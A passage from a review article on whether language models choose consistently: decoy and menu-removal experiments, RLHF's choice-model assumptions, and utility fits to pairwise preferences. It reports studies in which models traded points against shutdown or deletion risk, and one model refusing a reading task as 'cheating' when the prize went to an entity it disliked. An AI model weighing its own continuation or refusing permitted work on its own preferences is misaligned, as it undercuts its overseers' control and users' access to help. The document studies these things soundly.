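Laya, a similar model whose internals are public, computes an internal state for each option, and these states influence one another before the model turns them into scores. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) tested the released version and one they had trained further, using lists in which each longer menu contained the shorter ones. The log-odds of the correct answer over a fixed wrong one rose by between 0.24 and 2.07 nats each time the number of options doubled. In Jev, by contrast, unrelated padding eventually hurt the correct answer.

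Laya's software adds its own menu effect. The released version divides the scores by 1.91 when there are two options but by 0.5 when there are more than ten, so the same difference in scores produces log-odds almost four times as large on the longer list. Khan and colleagues undid this step before comparing menus. An experimenter could not do that with a closed model whose software worked the same way.

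They also asked Laya to compare each correct answer with every wrong one. In 22% to 38% of the errors on the longest lists, the correct answer had won all these comparisons. Laya had therefore chosen a wrong answer from the full list that it had rejected when the only other option was the correct one, which violates alpha. Some of these reversals may come from the order of the options. In a separate test, the researchers tried 24 orders of 12 options, and the released model changed its answer on 31% of the texts.

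A model that scores each option without seeing the others avoids the problem almost by definition. Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with one such model, Kev-4B, and with Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model that received the whole list in its prompt. They measured the probability Qwen assigned to each option's name. The accuracy figures below cover only texts for which Jev's choice had been close between two labels, and the 255-option lists included unrelated options as padding.

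| Model | Typical shift from one added option, in nats | Accuracy with 2 options | Accuracy with 255 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, options scored separately | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, options listed in the prompt | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

The scoring method may not explain all of the gap, because the three models are different. The Qwen model was barely better than chance with two options, which could have made its odds less stable. Kev-4B had the steadiest odds but lost the most accuracy as the list grew. It also came close to Luce's prediction for the paraphrase, so adding a reworded copy of a wrong answer took probability from the right one.

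A fairer comparison uses Jev for both methods. Rajput and colleagues asked it a separate yes/no question about each option and took the option with the highest probability of "yes". Adding options moved the ratio between two such probabilities by less than 0.02 nats. But asking about each option separately was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than showing Jev the whole list, and with 128 options it scored 69.3%, against 84.9%. A likely reason is that several labels can fit a text reasonably well. A message about a late refund deserves a "yes" for both "refund" and "late refund", and comparing the two makes it easier to see that the second fits better.

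Menu independence therefore has a drawback, at least for Jev. Rajput and colleagues suggest using the whole list to pick an answer, and asking separate questions to get scores that can be compared across lists.

### What preference training assumes

Developers commonly train language models on people's comparisons of possible responses, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They first train a *reward model*, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

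$$\frac{\exp r(x, y_1)}{\exp r(x, y_1) + \exp r(x, y_2)}.$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is Luce's model for two options. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces its use in RLHF to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who justified it as a special case of Luce's rule. Luce's full model is the natural extension to longer lists of responses.

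*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) argues that people's choices between texts can't satisfy IIA, because almost any text has near-equivalents. Suppose that 60% of people like detailed answers and 40% like short ones. If they are offered two detailed answers and a short one, 30% choose each detailed answer and 40% choose the short one. A reward model that assumes IIA and is trained on these choices gives the short answer the highest score, although most people would prefer either detailed answer.

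Xu and colleagues produced this error in practice with answers about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 acted as the annotators and chose a GPT-4 answer over GPT-3.5's shorter ones about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs, with one answer from each system, predicted about 70% of the choices in new pairs. After training on sets of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, it predicted fewer than half of them. Xu and colleagues note that the flaw does little harm in the standard method, which uses pairs.

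*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two responses can't reveal the mix of tastes among annotators, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) offers a way to train on longer lists with other choice models. These could include *nested logit*, a random utility model in which similar options have correlated shocks, so a near-duplicate need not take probability equally from all the other options. The framework still assumes that a response's score doesn't depend on the other responses in the list.

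Training a model with such scores doesn't guarantee that its choices will satisfy IIA in a menu-removal experiment. The reward model assumes that $r(x, y)$ doesn't depend on which other responses an annotator compares with $y$. In a menu-removal experiment, however, the options are listed in the prompt, so removing one changes $x$. The reward model allows $r(x, y)$ to change when $x$ does.

The standard training objective makes this precise. It rewards high scores and penalises departures from the model as it was before this stage. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* sets out, the ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to

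$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the earlier model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. *Direct preference optimisation*, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, aims at the same solution. If the possible responses are the letters A and B, their log-odds are

$$\log\frac{\pi_0(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\lambda}.$$

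Deleting an option from the prompt can change both terms. Even if the reward model's scores for A and B did not depend on the menu, any menu effect in the earlier model would carry over in full.

Buchanan and Foster's last experiment shows that training on a utility function produces little menu independence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if $\beta$ were either 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, or 0.0045. Raising a portfolio's standard deviation from 20% to 30% lowers its utility by 0.05 under the first target and 2.25 under the second. On menus that the models had not seen in training, the estimates of $\beta$ were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

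An earlier version of the training, which aimed mainly to match the target odds between pairs, also reproduced the two risk attitudes. But the IIA index fell from 0.92 before training to 0.36 for the low target and 0.59 for the high one. The final version also penalized position effects and changes in the odds when a worse third portfolio appeared, and the index rose to 0.95 and 0.80.

Stronger preferences probably explain part of the fall, since training raised $\kappa$ from 0.04 to about 0.7 in both of the earlier models. Buchanan and Foster also set $\kappa$ directly to 1, 2 and 4 in the final version with the low target. The IIA indices were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, while the attitude to risk stayed much the same. The added portfolios in these tests were worse than both of the others, as they were in training, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of added option.

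## Measured violations in language models

A shift in the odds between two options often leaves a model's answer unchanged, so several researchers have counted how often the answer changes. Some of the highest rates of change come from film recommendations. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) on choices built from MovieLens-100K, a public collection of film ratings.

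| Condition | Violation rate across the four models |
|---|---|
| Alpha | 37–65% |
| IIA | 30–59% |
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Beta | 4–6% |

Upadhyay takes these conditions from social choice theory and lists IIA separately from alpha. IIA here presumably means that two films keep their order when another film is added or removed, unlike Luce's condition, which concerns ratios of probabilities. Upadhyay concludes that the models are much more consistent when comparing pairs than when choosing from sets, but the condition they violated least, beta, is also a condition on sets.

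### What chance and list order would produce

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often an agent with stable preferences would fail the same tests by chance. Suppose an agent follows Luce's model exactly, with weights of 6, 3 and 1 for three films. An experimenter asks it to choose from all three, removes at random one of the two films it didn't choose, and asks again. The agent changes its answer, and so appears to violate alpha, in 36% of such tests. If the experimenter asks about each of the three pairs once, the answers form a cycle 14% of the time.

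| | Apparent violations of alpha | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that picks uniformly at random | 50% | 25% |
| Luce's model with weights 6, 3 and 1 | 36% | 14% |
| Upadhyay's four models | 37–65% | 5–13% |

Noise alone can therefore make alpha look far worse than transitivity. Alpha fails whenever the second answer differs from the first, but only two of the eight possible patterns of three pairwise answers form a cycle. Longer menus widen the gap. An agent that picks at random from five films, and again from the four left after the experimenter removes one it didn't choose, changes its answer 75% of the time. At temperature zero, noise would explain little of the gap.

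List order can also create violations or hide them. A model that always recommends the first film on the list never violates alpha if the experimenter removes films and keeps the rest in order. If the experimenter removes one of the two films it didn't recommend from a list of three and shuffles the remaining two, the same model violates alpha half the time.

The violation rate for beta may be low because few tests gave it a chance to fail. Beta can fail only when a model accepts at least two films from the same menu. If the model did so in only one test out of ten, an overall rate of 5% would mean that beta failed in half of the tests where it could.

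A better experiment measures the noise separately, as Rajput and colleagues did by sending Jev identical calls. Chawla and colleagues accounted for noise in pairwise choices by simulating a single ranking with independent noise, and every model they tested was less transitive than the noise could explain. There is also good evidence that pairwise choices predict choices from larger menus poorly. When Khan and colleagues combined Laya's pairwise odds to predict its choices from longer lists, the predicted probability of the correct option was wrong by 9 to 23 percentage points on average.

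### Choosing among 18 watches

Chang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on two recent, inexpensive models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The options were 18 Apple Watches. The 8,807 menus included all 153 pairs, all 816 triples, and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size. The researchers gave each menu to each model 2,000 times, shuffling the order of the watches every time, and collected about 17.6 million replies per model.

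The model was told that it was buying a watch for itself with its own money and that it had to reply with only a number, without declining or asking questions. One menu offered a 46mm Series 11 in black aluminium for $329 and a 42mm one in rose gold for $299.

The condition they tested was random utility, which is weaker than Luce's IIA. They rejected it for both models, with p-values of 0.000.

| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
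|---|---|---|
| Distance from random utility | 13.39 | 7.22 |
| 95% confidence interval | 11.94–14.84 | 5.45–8.99 |
| Typical distance per menu | 0.143 | 0.077 |

The distance to the nearest random utility model covers all the menus, so it tends to grow with their number. Dividing it by the square root of the number of menus, 8,807, gives the typical distance per menu in the last row. Moving a share $\delta$ of the choices from one watch to another changes a menu's frequencies by a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$. The typical distances are therefore equivalent to moving about 10% of the choices in every menu for GPT-6 Luna and about 5% for DeepSeek.

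Sampling error would give even a perfect random utility model a positive distance. That distance would rarely exceed 1.5 if the model's replies varied as much as GPT-6 Luna's, or 1.8 if they varied as much as DeepSeek's, so sampling error can't explain the results.

It is less clear that DeepSeek is the more rational of the two. The difference between the models is significant only at the 10% level. The confidence intervals also suggest that DeepSeek's replies were more varied. Let $D$ be the average probability that two replies to the same menu name different watches. The expected squared sampling error over all the menus is then

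$$\frac{8807 \times D}{2000}.$$

Setting this equal to the square of each interval's half-width gives a $D$ of just under 0.5 for GPT-6 Luna and about 0.7 for DeepSeek. An agent that picks uniformly at random has a distance of zero, so DeepSeek's smaller distance may come from weaker preferences rather than better-ordered ones.

Shuffling ensures that no watch benefits on average from its position in the list, but position can still contribute to the distance. Suppose a model picks the first watch listed when there are two, but the better watch when there are three. It would then choose the better watch 50% of the time from a pair and 100% of the time from a triple, which violates regularity.

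The distance also doesn't show which menus caused the failure, or whether adding a watch ever made another one more popular. With four or more options, random utility can fail even when regularity holds, and 89% of the menus had at least four watches. Some of the menu dependence could be sensible, since a buyer unsure of the fair price can learn from the other prices on the page.

### Decoys in hiring

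Decoy experiments test regularity directly, with only two menus. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing post, one example has these candidates:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
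| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

Valkanova and Yordanov measured how much the probability of choosing a target candidate rose when a decoy was added to a menu of the target and a competitor. Any real rise violates regularity as well as Luce's IIA. The prompt described the candidates' two skills as equally important. The decoy was worse than the target on both but better than the competitor on patient care. Valkanova and Yordanov presented the candidates in every order. For GPT-3.5 they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, and for GPT-4 they collected 100 replies per order, or 600 per menu.

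Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 choose the target more often for all six jobs, and GPT-4 for five. The exception was mechanical engineer, where GPT-4 chose the target more often only when the decoy had the same degree as the target. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target more when the two candidates had the same gender, which the researchers indicated only by writing "his" or "her".

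They also varied the decoy's qualifications across the whole range. A decoy that was worse than the competitor but not the other candidate helped the competitor, and one that was worse than both made little difference. Psychologists find the same pattern in people. It is hard to attribute to the mere presence of a third candidate, because every case had one.

Some of the added candidates were *phantom options*, which the agent can see but not choose. They were better than the target but had no work permit. They also tended to make the agent choose the target more often, though less consistently.

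Decoys can arise by accident in hiring, for example when a database holds both an old and a current CV for the same person. Applicants could also exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name.

### Removing an answer from a ranking

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, used the term IIA for a condition on rankings, which requires the order of the remaining options to stay the same when one is removed. They took 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and had five models rank the four answers from best to worst at temperature zero. They then deleted one answer and compared the new ranking of the other three with the old one.

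On a similarity scale where 100 means no change, the models scored between 65 and 81 when the researchers deleted a wrong answer, and between 50 and 66 when they deleted the correct one. The second result is weak evidence about coherence, because the model then has to rank three wrong answers, and knowing the subject may give it no reason to prefer any of them. Alpha doesn't cover this case either, because it applies only when the chosen option stays on the menu.

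The first result is more troubling, but position may explain part of it. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers in both orders, it preferred the same answer both times in only 67% of cases. A model this sensitive to position could rerank the remaining answers when one is removed, just because some have moved up the list.

### The pull of the middle option

Valkanova and Yordanov also found strong signs of the compromise effect in GPT-4. The model favored the target candidate more when a more extreme third candidate made the target's qualifications the most balanced of the three. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found attraction, compromise and similarity effects in several GPT models, as well as the *repulsion effect*, in which a decoy makes the option it resembles less popular. The menu still affected the models'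 responses when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of decisions.

Attraction and repulsion are opposite effects, so a finding that models show both is informative only if it specifies which decoys produce each. Xie and colleagues mapped this, and report that the models' maps differed somewhat from people's.

The compromise effect also appears in office decisions. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of a software package's documentation, reports a test of GPT-4o-mini on five tasks: routing support tickets, handling alerts, moderating content, screening job applicants and approving purchases. Each task had five possible actions, ten cases and five versions of the instructions. The model chose from all ten pairs of actions and from five of the ten triples.

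At temperature zero, with one reply per menu, a single ranking explained all 15 choices in 74% of the case and instruction combinations for job screening and 92% of those for alerts. PrefGraph uses IIA to mean that adding a third action doesn't reverse the choice between the first two, which is equivalent to alpha when only one action is picked. It reports 37 reversals, 15 of them in job screening. That is about 3% of the 1,250 triples in the design, far below the rates for film recommendations. Many of the office cases had an obvious answer, and films that someone might enjoy equally are probably harder to rank.

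In one reversal, an applicant had five years of relevant experience but no computer science degree. When the model could either put the application on hold or arrange a phone interview, it arranged the interview. When it could also reject the applicant, it chose the hold. PrefGraph calls this a compromise effect. Another explanation is that "hold" means something different on the two menus. A hold may amount to a rejection when a recruiter can't reject anyone, and this applicant didn't deserve a rejection, whereas a hold just keeps the application open when rejection is also an option.

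PrefGraph also mentions serious moderation cases in which the model refused to pick any of the mild actions offered. The software counted these refusals as violations, but they look more like the model following a norm that forbids some choices.

The same model answered each menu 20 times at temperature 0.7 to test whether its choice frequencies fitted a random utility model. The pass rate averaged about 62% across the five tasks, compared with 84% for the single-ranking test at temperature zero. PrefGraph concludes that repeated sampling reveals inconsistencies that single replies miss. Only 8% to 12% of menus produced mixed replies, so noise can't explain most of the reversals between menus.

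Sampling error could still explain some of the drop in the pass rate. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of picking an action from either a pair or a triple. If it gives 20 replies to each menu, there is about a 39% chance that it will pick the action more often from the triple than from the pair. A test that makes no allowance for sampling error would count that as a violation.

### Simulated consumers and shopping agents

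Companies have begun to use language models in place of people in market research, where decoys are a standard topic. A model may have been trained on descriptions of the classic experiments, so it could reproduce their results without showing the same effects with unfamiliar products. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 pre-registered studies with new questions, including one study on attraction and compromise effects. They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

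Across 164 outcomes from all 19 studies, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the ways the twins misrepresent people. A shop that tested a decoy on simulated customers could therefore misjudge its effect on real ones.

Shopping agents' choices matter more directly because they spend real money on a user's behalf. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, in which researchers varied ratings, prices and persuasive nudges. Even GPT-4o Mini, one of the less sensitive models, chose products about 20 percentage points more often when they had higher ratings, more than four times the increase seen in humans. Prices mattered less when the ratings differed, which the researchers interpret as a sign that agents apply their criteria in order.

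Decoys could influence an agent that did this. For example, the agent might discard any product rated more than 0.3 stars below the best one on the page, then buy the cheapest of the rest.

| Earphones | Rating | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | $20 |
| B | 4.4 | $25 |
| C | 4.6 | $60 |

The agent buys A when the page lists only A and B. When the page also lists C, A's rating is more than 0.3 stars below the best, so the agent buys B. This is two-stage shortlisting, and it violates alpha. The seller of B would gain from listing C even if nobody bought C.

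Anyone testing real agents for such effects has to control for the position of the options. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects that differed between models and persisted when the interface changed. Agents' choices also shifted when a provider upgraded its model, so a decoy that works on one version may not work on the next.

### Scale and reasoning

The comparisons below show no clear trend with model size, though larger models should show less menu dependence if limited ability caused it. The first three rows use Buchanan and Foster's IIA index, which measures how steady the odds between two portfolios remain when a worse one is added. The last two use the similarity scores that Zhao and colleagues measured after deleting a random wrong answer. Higher values mean more consistent choices on both measures.

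| Family | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.92 | 70B: 0.76 |
| Qwen 3 | 8B: 0.64 | 14B: 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | mini: 0.59 | full: 0.30 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 72B: 75.2 | 110B: 74.6 |
| GPT | 3.5: 69.7 | 4o: 81.3 |

The larger Llama and Qwen 3 models also had stronger preferences between portfolios, which would magnify any shift in the odds. That doesn't explain the result for GPT-4o, whose preferences were weaker than GPT-4o mini's. In the hiring experiment, the decoy effect was larger on average for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. All these models are old. Chang and colleagues tested a much newer one, GPT-6 Luna, but their result shows only that it still fails a demanding test.

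There is even less evidence about the effect of reasoning. One of PrefGraph's five sets of instructions had GPT-4o-mini reason in numbered steps. Averaged over the five tasks, a single ranking then explained the choices in 86% of cases, compared with 80% under the most basic instructions. With 50 cases each, that is a difference of three cases. In the random utility test, the averages were 65% and 61%. Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning increased position effects in the four models they tested this on, and larger position effects would tend to make menu effects worse.

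Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, conclude that neither scale nor reasoning reliably reduces sensitivity to context. Their experiment covers 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it doesn't measure menu dependence, because the model always chooses between a standard product and a premium one, with no third option added. The researchers instead vary the description of the purchase and, in some trials, the premium product's price or quality. In one pair of descriptions, the buyer is either treating themselves after a small reward or making an ordinary purchase.

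On average, models chose the premium product more than twice as often when the description suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Much of this difference may be reasonable, since someone who wants a treat probably cares more about quality.

The effect of scale depended on the model family. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to the description than the two smaller ones, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. Reasoning did not reduce sensitivity in any Qwen 3 model, and it increased sensitivity in the 8B and 14B versions. Sun and colleagues suggest that later training, including training on human feedback, may cancel out any consistency models gain from scale.

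They also found that the description mattered most when a model had no strong preference between the two products. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices, position also mattered most when the model had no strong preference, so a decoy might too. The benchmark already has five versions of each product, rising in price and quality, so offering three neighbouring versions instead of two would test for the compromise effect.

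## What pairwise preference tests show, and training for consistency

The menu experiments show no clear trend with model size. The best-known claim that larger models are more coherent comes from a different kind of test, in which a model compares two outcomes at a time.

### Fitting a utility to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only A or B as an answer. They usually collected ten replies per prompt at temperature 1, and they presented each pair in both orders. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers tested only some, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or that they had seldom compared.

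They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome's utility is normally distributed, with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$ for outcome x. The model treats the utilities of different outcomes as independent, so the probability of choosing x over y, written $P(x \succ y)$, depends only on

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

and equals the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The larger the model, the more accurately the fitted utilities predicted its choices from pairs left out of the fitting. Among triples drawn at random, cycles fell below 1% for the largest models, whereas random answers would produce them 25% of the time.

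A cycle rate below 1% is easier to reach than it may seem. Suppose an agent follows Luce's model, and three outcomes are spaced so that it picks the better of two neighbours 95% of the time. Its choices then form a cycle in only about 0.5% of such triples. Many triples from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes are probably spaced at least that widely. Chawla and colleagues' comparison with a noisy ranking was a stricter test, and every model failed it.

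Some models also gave the same letter in both orders when they had no clear favourite. GPT-4o tended to answer A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because the utility model fits better when they average the two orders. But a position effect can hide a real preference. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1 nat, enough to pick x 73% of the time, and being listed first adds 2 nats. It picks x 95% of the time when x comes first and 27% when x comes second, which averages to 61% rather than 73%.

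Even a perfect fit to a model's pairwise choices wouldn't show how it chooses from three options. Choices from pairs alone can't violate contraction consistency, and a regret minimiser can rank options consistently in pairs yet violate contraction consistency when choosing from three.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* challenges the claim using only pairwise comparisons. Its researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, varying one relevant property. This gave 146 seven-step ladders, of which 100 passed a check by GPT-5.5. The researchers compared every step with the same 30 statements, 20 times each, ten in each order.

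As the outcome on the ladder improves, a coherent model should choose it over a fixed statement at least as often as before. Each model produced 3,000 curves to test for this. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of these curves never fell from one step to the next. The models could nearly always tell which step was better, since they picked the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time.

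The table covers the six models the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. A curve has a clear trend if a statistical test shows that choices follow the order of the steps.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
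| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Size didn't predict the score within the GPT-5.4 family, where the mid-sized model did best. Reasoning raised the score for five of the six models and lowered it for GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

In an example from slides by MINT, the laboratory behind the study, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between saving one alligator and various levels of human happiness. Its chance of choosing happiness fell at two points as the level rose. A fall from above 50% to below it creates a cycle, because the model prefers the higher level of happiness to the lower one, the lower one to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to the higher one.

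Smaller falls can also be inconsistent. Let $s$ be one step, $t$ the next one up and $x$ the fixed statement. Under random utility,

$$P(s \succ x) \leq P(t \succ x) + P(s \succ t),$$

because any ranking that puts $s$ above $x$ but $t$ below $x$ must put $s$ above $t$. If a model picks the worse of two neighbouring steps 3% of the time, its curve can fall by at most 3 percentage points there. The smallest fall that 20 replies can reveal is 5 points, although with so few replies a small fall could be chance.

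The score has a flaw, however, because it counts a completely flat curve as never falling. A model that always answered A would choose the ladder's outcome exactly half the time at every step and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the study but also the fewest curves with a clear trend, so flat curves probably account for some of its high score. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all six models, which suggests that part of its benefit came from flattening curves.

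The lowest score, 10.1%, is misleading for the opposite reason. It belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, whose probabilities the researchers read directly. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so a curve fails if it dips even slightly. Yet a curve that moves in only one direction explained 96% of the variation in this model's results, slightly more than it did for Opus.

These findings are compatible with low cycle rates because random triples from 500 assorted outcomes seldom include two versions of the same thing, whereas the ladders consist of them. A fitted utility can predict most choices and still miss these local reversals. In a separate test on the ladders, a regression predicting held-out choices from the step ranked a pair of choices correctly 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the steps. The models responded to how good each outcome was, but less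 reliably than a single utility function would require.

### Points against penalties

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, varied the severity of outcomes that affect the model itself. In their game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as a period of shutdown or a chance of deletion. They tested five kinds of penalty, plus a sixth version in which picking 2 earned free time. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with 50 replies at each level.

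The researchers tested eight models on all six versions and classified the 48 combinations by how choices changed with severity.

| Classification | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Smooth change or sharp threshold, counted as coherent | 5 (10.4%) |
| Weak trade-off | 17 (35.4%) |
| No trade-off | 26 (54.2%) |

They conclude that current models lack unified preferences, but "no trade-off" is a poor measure of incoherence. In 14 of those 26 combinations, the model's choices didn't vary with severity. The goal given in the prompt is to maximise points, so a model that takes three points every time is following that instruction consistently.

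The "weak" category also includes some very strong responses. GPT-4o's choices swung by 100 percentage points as the chance of deletion rose, but the researchers rated the trade-off weak because the change was irregular. They found such irregularity in 45.8% of all combinations. It is better evidence of inconsistency, though some of it could come from sampling error.

Two of the coherent models differed widely in the risk of deletion they accepted. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when there was no chance of deletion and stopped as soon as the chance reached 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking them until the chance reached 50%.

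A model might avoid a penalty only because the penalty would stop it from earning points later. To test this, the researchers told the models that it was the last round. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed its choices, so future points don't seem to explain its behaviour. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the estimated effect shrank only from 0.20 to 0.16, and this test used 10 replies per level instead of 50.

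### Whether the preferences predict other behaviour

If a fitted utility describes what a model is trying to achieve, it should predict behaviour outside the test. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on five frontier models. They had each model choose between every pair from a set of 72 entities that a user might donate to, and used the choices to rank the entities. They then looked for the same preferences in separate conversations.

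| Behaviour | Rank correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Ranking 36 of the entities in one reply | 0.91–0.92 |
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94–0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80–0.91 |
| Refusing more often to advise on less-preferred entities | 0.57–0.83 |

Asking for advice on pairs is almost the same as asking the original question, so the high correlation is not very surprising. The ranking of 36 entities is more informative because it moves from pairs to a long list. Even with a correlation of 0.91, about one pair in eight is typically in the opposite order, so there could still be many menu effects.

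The evidence that preferences affect how well models work is much weaker. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, but the larger effect was only about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. One model tended to be less accurate when it preferred the entity, and two showed no relationship. The study found no effect on harder tasks that required tools, though it had too little data to detect a small one. Training models to be helpful may override such preferences, or the preferences may be associations learned from text that influence little besides advice.

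*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that, in two open models, a direction in the model's internal activity predicts which of two tasks it will choose, and continues to do so when different prompts change the choice. A utility fitted under one prompt may therefore describe only the character the model is playing at the time.

### Costs recovered from medical decisions

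The reasons a model gives do not always reflect its preferences. When the prize would go to an entity it ranked low, one model in Slama and colleagues' study was more likely to refuse a reading question on the ground that answering would be cheating.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared models' stated objectives with those their decisions imply. In four areas of medical diagnosis, they asked models to give probabilities for the unknown facts and to make a decision. They then fitted a discrete choice model to find the weights on different errors that best explained the decisions.

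Suppose a missed disease costs $M$ and an unnecessary treatment costs $F$. If the disease has probability $p$, treating has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}.$$

A model that starts treating patients once the probability of disease reaches 10% is acting as if a missed disease were nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If it describes the two errors as equally bad, that doesn't match its decisions. If a user tells it to weigh them equally, its treatment threshold should move to 50%.

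Yamin and colleagues found that many models were internally coherent to a nontrivial degree, but that the models had significant weaknesses in reporting their preferences and in adopting preferences a user specified. Asking a model what it is trying to achieve therefore cannot replace observing its choices.

The method's estimate of how a model weighs the two errors is only as reliable as the probabilities the model states. A model that says 10% but acts as if the probability were 50% may weigh the errors equally, yet the method would infer that it weighs one nine times as heavily as the other. Such a mismatch is plausible, since Isaiah Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated beliefs did not fully explain their choices.

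### Penalising inconsistency

Developers could also try to train the inconsistency away. Andrews proposes doing this with theorems that give the conditions under which some objective can explain a set of choices. Developers can use the model's own answers to compute a penalty that is zero exactly when such an objective exists, so they don't need human feedback or a list of correct answers.

One version uses the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Under GARP, a shopper whose choices reveal a preference for one bundle over another, directly or through a chain of choices, never buys the second when the first would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with every good explains them all.

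Suppose a shopper has $10 on each of two days.

| | Apple price | Banana price | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $8 |
| Day 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $8 |

On each day the shopper could have bought the other day's bundle for less, so the purchases violate GARP. The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how much we would have to shrink the shopper's budget when comparing the two bundles to remove the contradiction. Here the index is 0.8, and Andrews's penalty is 1 minus the index, or 0.2.

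Andrews proposes similar penalties for probabilities and for bets.

| Answers from the model | Penalty | What a zero penalty guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of related events | The largest sure profit someone could make by betting against them, per dollar staked | One probability distribution fits them all |
| Purchases at different prices | 1 minus the efficiency index | One utility function explains them all |
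| Investments that pay out in different circumstances | 1 minus a similar index for bets | One set of beliefs and one utility function explain them all |

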